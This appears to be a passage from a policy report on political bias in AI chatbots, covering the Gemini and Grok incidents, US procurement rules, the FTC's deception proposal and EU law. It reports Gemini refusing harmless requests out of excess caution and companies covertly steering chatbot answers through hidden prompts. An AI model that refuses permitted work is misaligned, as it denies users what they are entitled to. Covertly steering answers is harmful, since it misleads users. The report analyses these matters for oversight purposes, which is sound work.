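The Gemini episode of February 2024 involved images and a lean in the opposite political direction from Grok's. About three weeks after Google added a feature to the Gemini app that generated images of people, users began sharing historically inaccurate results, including Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms and American founders who were not white. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

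The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for the product, explained the fault in a post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong*. Google wanted requests for images such as football players or someone walking a dog to produce people of various backgrounds, since its users live all over the world. But its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan added that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

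Google admitted that it wanted diversity but denied that it wanted the historical errors. The images support the denial, because a company trying to promote diversity would gain nothing from showing Nazis as racially diverse. Critics saw the errors as proof of a political agenda at Google. The errors do show that the company had put a cultural preference into the product, which counts as an instilled lean even though Google didn't intend the results.

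Google did not publish the instruction. "Tuning" could refer to training, standing instructions or a step that rewrites the user's request before it reaches the image model, so outsiders could not reproduce the change as the Times later did with Grok's. Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate images of people in August 2024, starting with paying users.

### How the cases compare

| Episode | What the company intended | Instruction text | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
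|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025: sources on Musk and Trump | xAI says one employee acted alone | Open to users | Users read the prompt | Brief; removed once users objected |
| Grok, May 2025: South Africa | xAI says the change was unauthorized | Missing from xAI's explanation | Irrelevant replies, almost at once | Under two days |
| Grok, July 2025: media and political incorrectness | Matches Musk's public complaints | Published | Within about two days | Partly withdrawn, then restored on July 15 |
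| Grok, July 2025: antisemitic posts | xAI says old instructions returned by accident | Published only afterwards | Offensive replies, within a day | 16 hours |
| Grok 4, July 2025: searches for Musk's views | xAI says unintended | No such instruction found | Visible searches, within about two days | Under a week before xAI's fix |
| Gemini, February 2024: images of people | Diversity intended, errors not | Not published | Absurd images, after about three weeks | Google paused images of people for six months |

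Whether xAI's account of its employees is true matters for judging Musk, but much less for judging the product. The company gave those employees the ability to change what Grok told millions of people, and users received the altered answers in both cases. Under the definition used for an instilled lean, an unauthorized change counts as much as an authorized one.

Changes came to light fastest when they produced bizarre output or when people could read the instruction behind them. The less conspicuous shifts on economics and government took much longer to establish, even though xAI had published the relevant prompts. Users suspected a move to the right in July, but the Times didn't publish its measurements until September. Other changes may well have gone unnoticed, so the known cases probably overrepresent clumsy ones.

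Prompt changes are also easy to reverse, so a lean they cause may not last. xAI moved Grok left and then right again within days. A lean from training would usually last until the company retrained or replaced the model, and it would leave no public text for others to test. To detect either kind, an auditor should put a fixed set of questions to both the app and the API every day, and save the full answers and any published prompt. A sudden shift in the app alone would point to the prompt, the search settings or the filters, while a shift in both on the day of a new release would point to the model.

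## What developers disclose, and what US government buyers can demand

The New York Times could measure the effect of Grok's July 2025 instructions because xAI had published them. Outside auditors depend largely on what developers choose to disclose about their chatbots, but US federal agencies can make disclosure a condition of buying. Since 2025, agencies have also had to require political neutrality in the language models they buy.

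### What the companies publish

| Company | Published material on political leans | What an auditor can do with it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model Spec; the method of its 2025 bias test, with ten sample questions | Compare ChatGPT's answers with the written rules | Most of the test questions |
| Anthropic | System prompts, constitution, 1,350 prompt pairs, judge's instructions, scores | Rerun the test on any model | Which side the judge preferred when a pair was uneven |
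| xAI | Grok's system prompts and their history | Replay old prompts | Instructions missing from the history |
| Meta | Llama 4's weights; refusal and lean figures | Run the model without Meta's filters | The prompts and scoring behind the figures |
| Google | Weights of its Gemma models | Run Gemma outside any Google product | The instruction behind Gemini's 2024 image errors |

System prompts are the most useful of these documents for finding the cause of a lean, but the published text may be incomplete, as Grok's was in July 2025. An auditor can ask an assistant to repeat its instructions and compare the reply with the published version. A mismatch is worth investigating, though it doesn't prove that there is a hidden instruction.

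A developer's behaviour rules give an auditor a standard that the company has already accepted. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, so an auditor can find the wording that applied when a model came out. Under the spec, ChatGPT should by default take an objective point of view on contested questions and describe the main positions fairly. Anthropic replaced its constitution in January 2026 with a much longer document that gives more space to reasons than to rules. Under the new version, Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but should avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. Both companies let businesses that build on their models change some of these defaults, so a slanted answer from another company's product doesn't necessarily break the developer's rules.

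The Model Spec's rule "Don't have an agenda" is hard to test because it is about motive, which counting answers cannot establish. Anthropic's aim that nobody should be able to identify Claude as liberal or conservative is easier to test. An auditor could show 400 answers to readers, each to a different reader, and ask them to guess whether Claude is liberal or conservative. If the guesses were random, about half would be "liberal", with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 60 percent would be hard to explain by chance. The auditor would also need to include some balanced texts written by people, in case readers expect chatbots to be liberal.

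Published rules don't show how a company applied them in training. An auditor would also need the guidelines given to raters, which companies rarely publish. The guidance that xAI reportedly gave its reviewers, for example, became known through the press. Filters and search rankings are also mostly hidden. An auditor can see which sources an assistant cites, but usually not which ones the search tool ranked lower or the model didn't use. Companies can also change a model or a filter without announcing it.

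### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that federal agencies buy. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which restates the principles and tells agencies how to apply them.

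The first principle is truth-seeking. When a user wants facts or analysis, the model must be truthful, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second is ideological neutrality, which requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

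The first part of this exception clearly covers an official who asks for the strongest conservative case against a carbon tax, because the official has prompted the slant. The second part is less clear, because the memo does not define "readily accessible". A published system prompt might qualify, even if users had to look for it on another website. If so, this part of the principle would work mainly as a disclosure rule. xAI could defend its instruction to treat media viewpoints as biased by pointing out that it had published the instruction, while a company that kept the same instruction secret would have no such defense.

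The rule against intentional bias may not cover the left lean that many models share, because that lean is probably largely a by-product of training. It could still conflict with the requirement that models be neutral tools. An agency that relied on the rule about intent would need evidence from inside the company.

The two principles resemble two of the standards auditors use, expert consensus and equal treatment, and they can conflict in the same way. The memo doesn't rank the principles, but it recognises that their relevance depends on the task. It treats truth-seeking as likely to matter more for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

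The order is less neutral than the principle. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes the principle's full wording. The quoted text gives "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of an ideological dogma and includes no example from the right. Vought's version leaves out the reference to DEI, but a memo that implements an order cannot change the order.

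### What the OMB memo requires

OMB issued M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. It applies to any language model an agency buys, for any use except in national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to follow it. It doesn't cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administrative work. Agencies that use a model under a free open-source licence don't have to apply the requirements, but should check the model against the principles first.

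Every new solicitation or order for a language model must contain terms on the two principles. Agencies should add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend a contract. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires in December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

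Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

This adds little to what large developers already publish. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 would probably meet the second requirement, even though it lists no test of political bias.

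An agency can ask for more documentation if its planned use justifies it. Vought suggests that this may apply to models the public will use.

| What agencies may also request | How it could help trace a lean |
|---|---|
| System prompts, especially on incomplete, contradictory or disputed information | Shows instructions that users can't see |
| Types of output that filters restrict | Helps separate a filter's refusals from the model's own |
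| The vendor's bias tests, with methods and results | Lets the agency judge the test as well as the score |
| Training done abroad, and changes made to comply with foreign rules | Could reveal the influence of content rules such as China's |
| Changes made by a vendor that did not develop the model | Shows where the product differs from the original model |

These requests would fill several gaps in voluntary disclosure. Rater guidelines are not on the list, but an agency could ask for them, because the listed items are only examples and include actions during post-training. A reseller may not have any of this information, though, and Vought acknowledges that agencies will often depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

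Where practicable, agencies should avoid making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, though they are not banned from doing so. Following this advice hardly limits a check for political bias, because an agency can measure a product's lean by asking it questions.

Agencies must also give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Such reports can alert an agency to a problem, but they can't measure a chatbot's lean, because people are more likely to notice slant against their own side. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 left-slanted and 100 right-slanted answers, and conservative staff report 30 of the left-slanted ones while liberal staff report 10 of the right-slanted ones. The reports would suggest a left lean that the chatbot doesn't have.

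A single biased answer is not enough for an agency to end a contract under the memo. Agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, which would support termination if a vendor refuses to correct a failure the agency has identified.

The memo does not explain how to establish such a failure. It contains no set of questions, no definition of the political centre and no pass mark. It comes closest when it gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a method a vendor might use. Anthropic had published a test of this kind a month earlier.

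### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting officers, comes closest to requiring a real test. It covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function. For now it excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories, because the department found the policy hard to apply to research.

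The attached contract clause defines neutrality to mean that, by default, the system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This part of the definition doesn't depend on intent, so an unintended lean could violate it. Read literally, it also conflicts with truth-seeking, since a system that gives the evidence on vaccine safety disfavors the viewpoint that vaccines are dangerous.

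Contractors must run documented tests for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, including prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible. They must confirm every year that the system still complies, and give the department a summary on request. The clause does not make clear who chooses the questions, because it refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which seems to combine two drafts.

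If the department finds a material failure, it can give the contractor time to fix it at no extra cost. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or end the contract.

The clause still has no pass mark. A contracting officer could not use it to decide whether Llama 4's 66 percent on Anthropic's test was acceptable. An agency could supply what is missing by defining

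net lean = (pairs in which the left-wing answer was better − pairs in which the right-wing answer was better) / all pairs

and setting a limit of, say, 5 percentage points in either direction. Suppose a contractor runs 1,000 pairs, and the judge prefers the left-wing answer in 70 and the right-wing answer in 30. The net lean is 4 points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 2 points if the pairs are independent. The estimate is within the limit, but the true value could be nearly 6. The contract would therefore have to specify whether the estimate or the whole interval must be within the limit. It would also have to name the judge and the topics, which can change the result as much as the model does.

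### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) manages contracts that agencies across the government use, so its terms reach many more vendors. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause released in March, followed the executive order closely. GSA published a second draft in June and a final version around the start of October.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
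|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Ideology | Bans manipulation in favor of dogmas, naming diversity, equity and inclusion | Bans it without the example | Ban on partisan or ideological judgments removed |
| Government tests | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Same | Kept, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
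| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Same | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs | Contracting officer sets a cap | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

The June draft was stricter on neutrality than the first (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). It dropped the "commercial efforts" qualifier, so a contractor could no longer excuse a failure by pointing to its AI provider's practices. It also listed ways ideological content might enter a model, such as through training data selection, fine-tuning and system prompts.

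The March draft did not require GSA to disclose its benchmarks. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* objects that the draft provided no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The law firm warns that a company's tests for demographic bias, which state laws increasingly require, could count as prohibited ideology. Two months later, the Energy Department required contractors to run such tests.

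Keeping test questions private prevents vendors from training their models to pass. But a vendor that can't see the questions or the scoring can't challenge a mistaken result. The June draft required the government to reveal its methods only if it cited biased AI as grounds for action against a contractor, which is a reasonable compromise.

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that the data company Palantir wanted the rule withdrawn and called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of contractors, objected that firms running somebody else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". This is a strong objection to a duty to "ensure" neutrality, since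 even developers don't fully control their models' politics. For example, xAI's instructions moved some of Grok's answers in the opposite direction from Musk's complaints. Digital rights groups also opposed the draft. EPIC (2026), with the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn, urged GSA to remove the neutrality requirements as "ill-defined".

GSA then dropped most of them. It issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets the agency apply the terms before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on October 19. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it overrides conflicting vendor terms, and GSA planned to include it in a November 6 update to its main schedule of contracts.

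The final clause also lacks a neutrality test. It requires the contractor to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy, and it lets the government run automated assessments for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chooses. A vendor could therefore meet its stated duty and the government could still stop using its model after assessing it against a standard the vendor had never seen.

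Contractors must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias in the model's output or reduces its truthfulness. This could expose some changes that companies now make without notice, but only if the contractor measures bias often enough to detect them. The seven-day deadline would also be too slow for an episode as short as the one behind Grok's antisemitic posts. The Energy Department requires advance notice of changes to training data, safety policies and content moderation that are likely to affect neutrality. Its clause doesn't list system prompts, although a quick change to the prompt is the best-documented way a company has altered its chatbot's politics.

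### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon's guidance is dated October 20, 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline. According to Harper, compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but the military services and other components can adapt the wording to each purchase and its risk. The guidance has three templates. The office that needs the AI system uses the first to select which transparency requirements apply. The second lists the documents for vendors to submit, and the third provides contract language.

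Harper's account mentions no test questions or pass mark. The guidance seems to rely mainly on documents and repeats OMB's requirement that a buyer obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies. Each component can choose its own requirements, so two components could reach different verdicts on the same model.

### Transparency or political pressure

The best argument for these rules is that they give buyers information outside auditors can't get. An agency that uses its full powers under M-26-04 can see system prompts, filter categories and the vendor's own bias results, and the Energy clause adds yearly checks. This is an improvement even if the neutrality requirement is badly drafted.

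The benefit may be small because most of the useful documents are optional. The public may not see any of them. The memo doesn't require agencies to publish what they receive, and GSA's March draft would have kept vendors' confidential documents secret unless a law required disclosure. Several agencies could ask for the same system prompt while independent auditors still had to guess its contents.

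Critics worry more about who decides what counts as ideological. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but worries that officials could label particular content "ideological" and refuse to work with a vendor because of it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration could still interpret the final GSA clause broadly to advance a political agenda, though he sees much less room for this than in the earlier drafts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" and considers the underlying requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

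The critics are right that the rules leave room for pressure on vendors. The order names a dogma from only one side, the government chooses the tests, and GSA can suspend a model at any time. A vendor that can't tell what would break the rules has an incentive to avoid answers that current officials might dislike. This could also affect ordinary users if a company changed the model it sells to everyone. A separate system prompt for government customers would limit that effect, and OMB lists customisable instructions among the controls an agency can ask about.

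But there is little evidence so far that the rules have changed any model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias tests within four months of the order. Anthropic had begun training Claude to be even-handed long before the order, however, so the timing doesn't show that the order caused the work.

The text of the Energy clause applies in both directions, so a model that systematically took either conservative or liberal positions on migration would fail it. Officials may not enforce it equally, but agencies could make this possible to check by publishing each notice of non-compliance, with the test used and the direction of the alleged lean. A mirrored test would also leave less to an official's judgement than a search for "ideological content", although whoever picks the topics could still influence the result.

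### Whether any contract has ended over neutrality

No agency is publicly known to have refused or ended a contract because a model failed the neutrality principles. The government's break with Anthropic in early 2026 concerned the company's limits on how the government used Claude, not a political lean in Claude's answers. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the government told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute reportedly about whether it could use them for all lawful purposes.

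The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the rules have had no effect. The Energy and GSA clauses are recent, and both the Energy clause and OMB's memo give vendors a chance to correct a problem before they lose a contract. An agency could also choose a different vendor without saying neutrality was the reason, and a company that expected trouble could adjust its model before bidding.

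## Consumer protection, free speech and rules outside the United States

Federal purchasing rules apply only to the models that US agencies buy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a policy that would cover the chatbots everyone else uses. In an announcement on July 1, the FTC (2026) argued that AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives".

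The proposal carries out Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, the day OMB issued its purchasing memo. The order directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and took comments until July 31.

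At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date, so a company or auditor should check for a final version before relying on it. A final statement would describe how the FTC intends to use Section 5, but it still would not be binding law, and the courts would decide whether the FTC had read the law correctly.

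### The deception theory

The FTC has used the same three-part test for deception since 1984, as PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains. A company must have made a representation, left something out or engaged in a practice. The conduct must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and it must be material, meaning it matters to the consumer's decisions. The proposal applies the test to AI systems in four steps.

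1. Companies advertise their systems as accurate and helpful. The FTC quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It concludes that users reasonably expect these systems to aim for the best answer they can give.
2. A company trains or instructs its system to pursue a different aim without telling users. In the FTC's example, a developer changes answers to factual questions to correct what it considers "historical injustices".
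3. Users then rely on the answers without knowing about that aim. The FTC cites a figure that more than 90 percent of users do not check what an AI system tells them.
4. The company can avoid liability by disclosing the aim. The further the product departs from what users would expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. A line in the terms of service is not enough.

The company's motive doesn't matter, so steering answers to comply with a state law is no more acceptable than steering them for political reasons. But the FTC objects to steering only when it is deliberate. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency does not object to hallucinations (false statements caused by technical limitations), although a company could still mislead users about how often they happen.

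Like the purchasing rules' ban on intentional bias, this limit probably leaves out the left lean that many models share. A company that found such a lean in its own tests and kept advertising its chatbot as unbiased would face more legal risk, but that would be an ordinary false-advertising case.

The first step is the weakest. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, accepts that Section 5 covers AI and that buried disclaimers don't work. But slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are what the FTC's own rules call puffery, an exaggeration that consumers don't take literally. When an advertisement implies a claim that isn't clear on its face, those rules require outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers understood it that way. The 90 percent figure shows that people rely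 on chatbots, but not what they believe about the aims of training.

The FTC also concedes that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. It therefore needs a way to tell which undisclosed aims are deceptive. The proposal exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits, and its examples of improper aims include "equity" and "left-wing ideology". Sayyed objects that an undisclosed safety rule steers users in the same sense as an undisclosed political aim. The FTC could defend the distinction with evidence that users expect safety rules but not political ones. This is probably true, but the proposal cites no survey.

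### The claim about Colorado

Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring AI companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". xAI challenged it in court on April 9, 2026, the US Department of Justice joined the case, and a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27. The state then replaced the law with a narrower one, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The FTC argues that the new version raises many of the same concerns, because a developer could still be liable for discriminatory results when a customer uses its product.

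According to the FTC, a developer facing this risk might alter accurate outputs without telling users. The FTC argues that because Section 5 forbids that deception, it would override the state law wherever the two conflict. Sayyed points out that the FTC's own fourth step undermines this argument, since a company could satisfy both governments by following Colorado's law and telling its users how it had adjusted the system. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC could instead argue that the state law is an obstacle to federal policy because it encourages changes that are hard to disclose fully. That would be difficult to prove because the law hasn't yet taken effect.

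The FTC also faces a problem with its legal authority. *In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), a joint comment by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, compares the proposal with an earlier policy statement on internet access from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC tried to enforce its principles against the cable company Comcast, but a federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because a policy statement does not give an agency new powers.

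Colorado's law also has little to do with chatbots' answers to political questions. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, so a chatbot's summary of the immigration debate would normally fall outside it. Reducing bias in the tools it does cover need not make them less accurate, as NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues on behalf of low-income consumers. If a hiring tool has learned from managers who underrated women, correcting for this could make it better at predicting who will do the job well.

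### The case for a right to know

Supporters of the proposal point out that users can't inspect a chatbot's training or, usually, its instructions. *AI has an opinion and it usually leans left* (Elliot, 2026), a Fox News opinion piece, presents disclosure as a right to know a product's agenda. The argument applies whichever way a chatbot leans. When xAI told Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased, a user who asked about crime or taxes had as much reason to want to know about that instruction.

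Disclosure would also be far cheaper than outside audits, which most users will never read. A company already knows what it told its raters and wrote in the system prompt, while outsiders have to infer it.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, extends the argument to foreign propaganda in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). It wants chatbots to label answers that rely heavily on state-controlled sources from adversaries such as China, Russia and Iran, and compares this to the FTC's rule that people who endorse a product must reveal hidden connections to the seller. It also cites a Pew finding that users click on the sources in AI search summaries only 1 percent of the time, so a list of links may not be enough.

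A label of this kind would be practical when a chatbot retrieves an article during a search. It would miss the effect that Waight and colleagues found, in which state media appear to influence a model through its training text, because no developer can trace each sentence of an answer to particular documents. The developer also hasn't steered the model in these cases, so the proposal would have to cover careless omissions as well as deliberate distortion.

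### The free-speech objections

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue mainly that the First Amendment protects developers' choices about training data, preferred answers and instructions as editorial judgments, just as it protects a newspaper's. They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that they have promised readers the truth, and requiring any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer.

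They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the US Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. The Court also wrote that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private speech. But it did not decide whether the same protection covers AI training, and Sayyed notes that members of the Court have treated this as an open question. The newspaper comparison also fits less well when a company promises to have no agenda and secretly has one, because the First Amendment protects false claims made to sell a product much less than it protects editorials.

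The second objection concerns compelled speech. The government can require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. The three groups argue that the FTC's disclaimer would go further by making a company say that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy. A developer that tells its model to mention the history of housing discrimination may think this makes the answers more accurate. It could truthfully publish the instruction, but if it had to call the instruction a distortion, it would be making a statement it disputes.

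This objection is convincing, and it suggests a better rule, which is to require companies to publish their existing system prompts. The groups say this might be constitutional, since a company would not have to describe its own values. They cite research by Anna Neumann and colleagues in which 89 percent of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. They also consider standard model cards possible, but think today's benchmarks are too unreliable for a legal mandate. Tests of political lean illustrate the problem, because their results can change with a word limit or a system prompt.

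The groups also object that there is no agreed measure of accuracy for political answers. They doubt that officials would judge even factual questions neutrally, and point out that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now disputes the statement that vaccines don't cause autism. A later administration could use the same power in the opposite political direction.

The free-market R Street Institute reaches a similar conclusion. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, Purnell and Thierer (2026) agree with the FTC that conflicting state AI laws are a problem and that Colorado went too far. But they distinguish between a state imposing an ideology and a private company choosing one. They argue that the FTC would have to compare each company's stated ideology with its code and outputs, which would make the government the judge of whether a model's politics are represented properly.

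Some people compare chatbots to video games, which can promote political values without disclosing them before a sale. Players can read reviews, and chatbot users can read audits such as Schaul's. But people use the two products differently. They may rely on a chatbot for tax advice, which few seek from a game, and game designers usually don't promise impartial answers. Reviewers can also play a whole game, while an auditor sees only a small sample of a chatbot's possible answers and may never see the instruction behind them.

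Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also predict unequal enforcement. They note that the FTC took no known action over Grok's antisemitic posts or its remarks about South Africa, while the Trump administration punished Anthropic, which the president called a "woke" company. Their concern is reasonable, but the examples don't show how the FTC would apply the proposal. The Grok episodes came before the proposal, and other parts of the government acted against Anthropic, largely over limits on the use of Claude.

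### Two invented products

Suppose one company sells an assistant called Commonweal and labels it "the progressive assistant" on its download page and above every conversation. Another company advertises an assistant called Plumb with the slogan "Straight answers, no agenda", but uses a hidden system prompt to instruct Plumb to favor arguments for lower taxes whenever a user asks about public spending.

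| What the FTC must show | Commonweal | Plumb | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about the product | Openly progressive | No agenda | Advertisements, app store pages, statements inside the app |
| Steering that contradicts the claim | None, because the lean is the advertised feature | A hidden instruction on taxes | System prompts, rater guidelines, internal messages |
| A change in the answers | Expected by users | More arguments for lower taxes | The same questions with and without the instruction |
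| Reasonable users likely to be misled | Unlikely | Likely | A survey of people who saw the advertisement |
| Importance to users' decisions | Not at issue | Probable | Evidence that users would have chosen or used it differently |

Commonweal would pass, even if an audit found that every answer leaned left. It could still break the law by making a false claim about something else, such as that a human expert had checked its statistics. A problem could also arise if a bank built its customer service on Commonweal and removed the label, because the bank's customers would have no reason to expect progressive answers. Arnold & Porter warn that companies that adapt someone else's model could face enforcement too.

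The theory works best in cases like Plumb, because the FTC could compare what the company promised with what it told its model to do, without deciding what the right level of tax is. Sayyed recommends limiting the policy to claims that can be checked this way, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint.

The FTC could test what users understood by showing Plumb's advertisement to 400 people and a version without the slogan to a control group of 400. If 60 percent of the first group and 35 percent of the control group believed that the company had built no political aims into the product, the slogan would account for the difference of 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The control group is needed because some people may assume that any chatbot is neutral.

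The FTC could then run 300 questions about public spending with and without the hidden instruction, much as The New York Times replayed Grok's prompts. If 15 percent of answers argued only for lower taxes without the instruction and 45 percent did with it, this would be strong evidence that the instruction worked. If the FTC didn't have the instruction, it would have only the 45 percent, which could equally come from the training text. An enforcer would therefore need to demand internal documents, and an outside audit could at most give it a reason to do so. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, notes that the FTC doesn't have to prove that any particular customer was deceived.

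The result would be much less certain if Plumb's slogan were "Meet your thinking partner", a real line that the FTC quotes. Users might still dislike the hidden instruction, but the company would have promised nothing specific about politics. The case would then depend entirely on the proposal's claim that all such marketing implies neutrality.

Gab's Arya, a real product, fits neither description. Gab advertises it as conservative, but it leaned left in Schaul's test. A buyer might complain that Arya lacked the advertised lean. Under the FTC's theory, though, Gab would have no hidden agenda to disclose, because it evidently didn't want Arya to lean left.

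### State attorneys general

States have their own consumer protection laws, and one attorney general made a similar argument a year before the FTC did. In July 2025, Missouri's Andrew Bailey wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after their chatbots were reportedly asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Bailey complained that three of six chatbots put Donald Trump last, and argued that this ranking ignored facts such as the US embassy's move to Jerusalem. He suggested that the companies might be misleading consumers, and demanded internal records about how they select or suppress information.

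Answers to a single question, apparently asked without systematic repetition, are very weak evidence that developers instilled a lean. The question also called for an opinion, so there was no correct ranking to compare the answers with. One of the six chatbots, reportedly Microsoft's Copilot, refused to rank the presidents, but Microsoft still received a letter.

Bailey did ask for the right kind of evidence, because internal records could show whether anyone had ordered that the chatbot treat Trump a particular way. But a demand for records burdens a company even if no case follows. If an official can demand records because a chatbot ranked a politician badly, the company has a reason to change the ranking or make the chatbot refuse. An attorney general could reduce this risk by first commissioning a repeated test with matched questions about politicians from both parties, and by identifying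 the advertisement that the answers contradict.

### European rules

The two most relevant European Union laws are the AI Act, which regulates AI models and systems, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services. EU law does not require chatbots to be politically neutral or treat every undisclosed lean as deception.

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. Developers must publish a summary of their training content and keep technical documentation of their main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is meant to optimize. Regulators can request this documentation, which could reveal a deliberate political aim, but the public has no general right to see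 it.

Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks, which includes using a model to distort the beliefs of large numbers of people. An ordinary political lean in a chatbot's answers about taxes would probably not count.

The Act's better-known transparency duty, which took effect in August 2026, is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not what its political leanings are. Stricter rules cover systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but general chatbots are not usually built for that purpose. Those rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but both the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a delay until December 2027.

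The Digital Services Act comes closer to covering political slant. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose to "civic discourse and electoral processes", take reasonable measures against them and pay for independent audits. These duties are in force, but they begin for each service only after the Commission designates it. X and Google Search are designated, so the duties can apply to Grok and Google's AI answers as features of those services. In January 2026, mainly because of sexualized images, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold, and the Commission was considering whether to designate it.

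A Dutch test shows why it matters that these duties don't depend on intent. Before the national election of October 29, 2025, the Dutch data protection authority asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat for voting advice and compared their answers with those of established Dutch voting tools. The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 56 percent of cases, and in over 80 percent for one chatbot. They hardly ever recommended some other parties, such as the center-right CDA, even when given views that exactly matched that party's positions.

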